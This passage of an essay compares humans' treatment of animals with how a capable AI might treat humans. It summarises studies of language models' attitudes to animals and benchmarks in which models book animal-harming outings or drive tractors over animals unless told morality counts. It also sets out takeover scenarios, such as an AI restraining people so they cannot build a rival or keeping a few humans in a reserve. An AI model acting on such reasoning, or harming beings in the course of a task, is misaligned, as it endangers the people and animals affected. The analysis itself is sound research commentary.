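Another experiment suggests that developers could easily get the wrong result. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports training an even smaller model on pairs of passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature of the writing. Cautious wording made the model's reasoning less favourable to animals. So did concrete sensory description, even though many human readers would find a vivid account of a hen's life more moving than a bare statement that cages are wrong.

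### Whether slight concern would be enough

Training might only partly succeed and produce an AI that cares slightly about humans. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether that would be enough to save them. Optimists point out that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

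Factory farming is evidence for the pessimists, who expect a more capable AI to treat humans badly. A year's eggs cost about $6 more to produce from aviary hens than from caged ones. That is 0.01% of a $60,000 income, yet most people who say they dislike cages have not been willing to pay it, even though their concern is real.

The optimists can fairly reply that one part in 10,000 is about 200,000 times more than one part in two billion. But an AI would have to decide what to do with people long before it could collect most of the Sun's energy. While it has only the Earth, leaving people a tenth of the land would mean giving up a tenth of what it could use. If several AIs are competing, one that spares people may fall behind, like a farmer who improves his sheds when his competitors don't. Even a mildly friendly AI would have a reason to restrain people, because they might build a rival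 AI.

The form of the concern matters as much as its strength. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.001 and its own projects a weight of 0.999. If each extra unit of energy is always equally useful for both purposes, it will give humans nothing, because every unit counts for 999 times as much in its own projects. But extra energy might matter less to it when a purpose already has plenty:

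Value = 0.999 × log(energy for its projects) + 0.001 × log(energy for humans)

An AI with these values would do best by giving humans exactly a thousandth of its energy, which could be far more than they use today.

Humans seem to care about rare wild animals in the second way. By the late 1980s only 27 California condors remained. Americans have since spent tens of millions of dollars on breeding and releasing them, and there are now more than 500. Few people spend that much on a common bird. An AI with this sort of concern might do little for eight billion humans and protect them only once about a thousand were left. Conservation also protects species more than individuals, so such an AI could be satisfied with keeping a few people in a well-run reserve.

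People can be generous to less capable beings, but they are selective about which ones. Americans spend around $150 billion a year on pets, while moving every caged laying hen in the country to an aviary would cost about $1 billion a year, at $6 a hen. People care about dogs and cats largely because they enjoy their company, and they have bred both to be good companions. If an AI felt the same way about humans, they would fare well, though it might want to change them to suit its tastes.

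Slight concern could therefore be enough, but cheapness alone does not guarantee it. Hens would be cheap to help too.

### How language models treat animals

Today's language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up human attitudes to less capable beings. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket or goose liver. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned using animals for fur more often (49%) than for meat (28%). This pattern is close to ordinary Western opinion, though whether 34% is too low depends on one's view of leather and meat.

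Models also distinguished between farmed and other animals. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal, the models complied 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins.

In the same study, all seven models had no preference between saving a person and saving a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, five chose the chimpanzee. An AI that also judged its own importance by mental ability might conclude that it matters more than people do. However, the models almost always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. The questions were designed for people, and their focus on mental ability may have made the models give it more weight.

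An AI's answers to questions may not predict what it does when carrying out a task. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings for customers who didn't mention animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided bullfights, camel rides and other uses of animals 65% of the time. The best model avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the worst about 19%. The researchers had made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so the low scores may reflect obedience to the customer more than indifference to animals. When the instructions described the travel company as an ethical brand that cared about animals, the rate of harmless choices rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points.

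*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI models use fuel to spare an animal. In a computer game, each model drove two tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually took 2 units of fuel, about 1% of a full tank. No tractor ever ran out of fuel. One version of the instructions said that the model's score included its morality, without defining the word, and the other did not mention morality. The table shows how often six of the models drove over the animal.

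| Model | With morality | Without morality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Hitting rocks damaged the tractor, and the models almost never hit them, so they understood the controls. Sparing animals didn't prevent a good harvest. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn from its own field while killing only three animals in 712 encounters.

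Some models drove over more animals when going around them took more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when the detour took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8, even with the morality instruction. Small changes in wording also affected the results. Removing four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 39% to about 4%. Filler text of the same length had no such effect.

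All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. Jotautaitė and colleagues found the reverse in text. The two results may have the same cause, because people often regard a pig as both food and a farmer's property. In the game, a model that respected property would spare the pig. But no model's output included this reason, and some models may have treated mice and opossums as pests.

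The tractor experiment is a game with no real victims, and the researchers told the models that they could flatten animals "for free". Most of these researchers, like Brazilek and Tidmarsh in the training experiment, work for a group that promotes compassion in AI. Still, the results make it hard to believe that current models reliably protect animals without being told to. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each killed fewer than 1% of the animals when told that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, so they were able to spare animals but usually did so only when their instructions gave them a reason.

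None of these studies tested how AI would treat humans if it no longer needed them. Developers train models extensively to avoid harming people but much less to protect animals, so the same model could drive over a pig and stop for a child. This difference supports the design argument as long as the training covers every situation that matters. The animals' treatment shows what can happen to interests that developers leave out of training.

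### Whether abundance would end factory farming

Some people expect AI to make the world so rich that factory farming ends. If wealth alone made people treat animals well, humans could hope for similar treatment from a rich AI. But the hope for animals rests mainly on substitutes for farmed meat. In 2013 scientists presented a beef burger grown from cells that cost about $300,000 to produce. Companies have since sold small amounts of cell-grown meat in Singapore and the United States, and AI could help find cheaper ways to grow it. Richer shoppers might also be more willing to pay extra for products from better-kept animals.

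So far, growing wealth has mostly increased the number of animals kept badly. The number of chickens killed per person has more than quadrupled since 1961, largely because more people can afford chicken. Suppose a country gets richer, doubles its chicken consumption from 100 birds to 200, and raises the share it keeps well from 10% to 50%. The average chicken is better off, but the number kept badly rises from 90 to 100.

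Rich countries also differ too much for wealth to be the main cause of good treatment. Americans are richer on average than people in the EU but keep a larger share of their laying hens in cages, and law explains much of that difference. People in rich countries can already afford the extra $6 a year for aviary eggs, so those who won't pay it now may well still refuse if their incomes rise tenfold.

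AI could also make factory farming cheaper, for example by monitoring sick birds in stacked cages. And some people may keep buying meat from animals even when substitutes are cheap. Even if they replaced four-fifths of the world's chicken production, farmers would still kill about 15 billion birds a year, more than twice as many as in 1961. Governments may also keep cell-grown meat from competing freely, since Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024.

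Abundance is therefore most likely to end factory farming if substitutes for animal products become cheaper and at least as good, or if voters who no longer depend on cheap meat ban the worst practices. Substitutes would spare animals because people would no longer gain from confining them, even if people cared no more about animals than they do now. Farmers would then stop breeding most chickens, and only people who liked having chickens around would have a reason to keep any.
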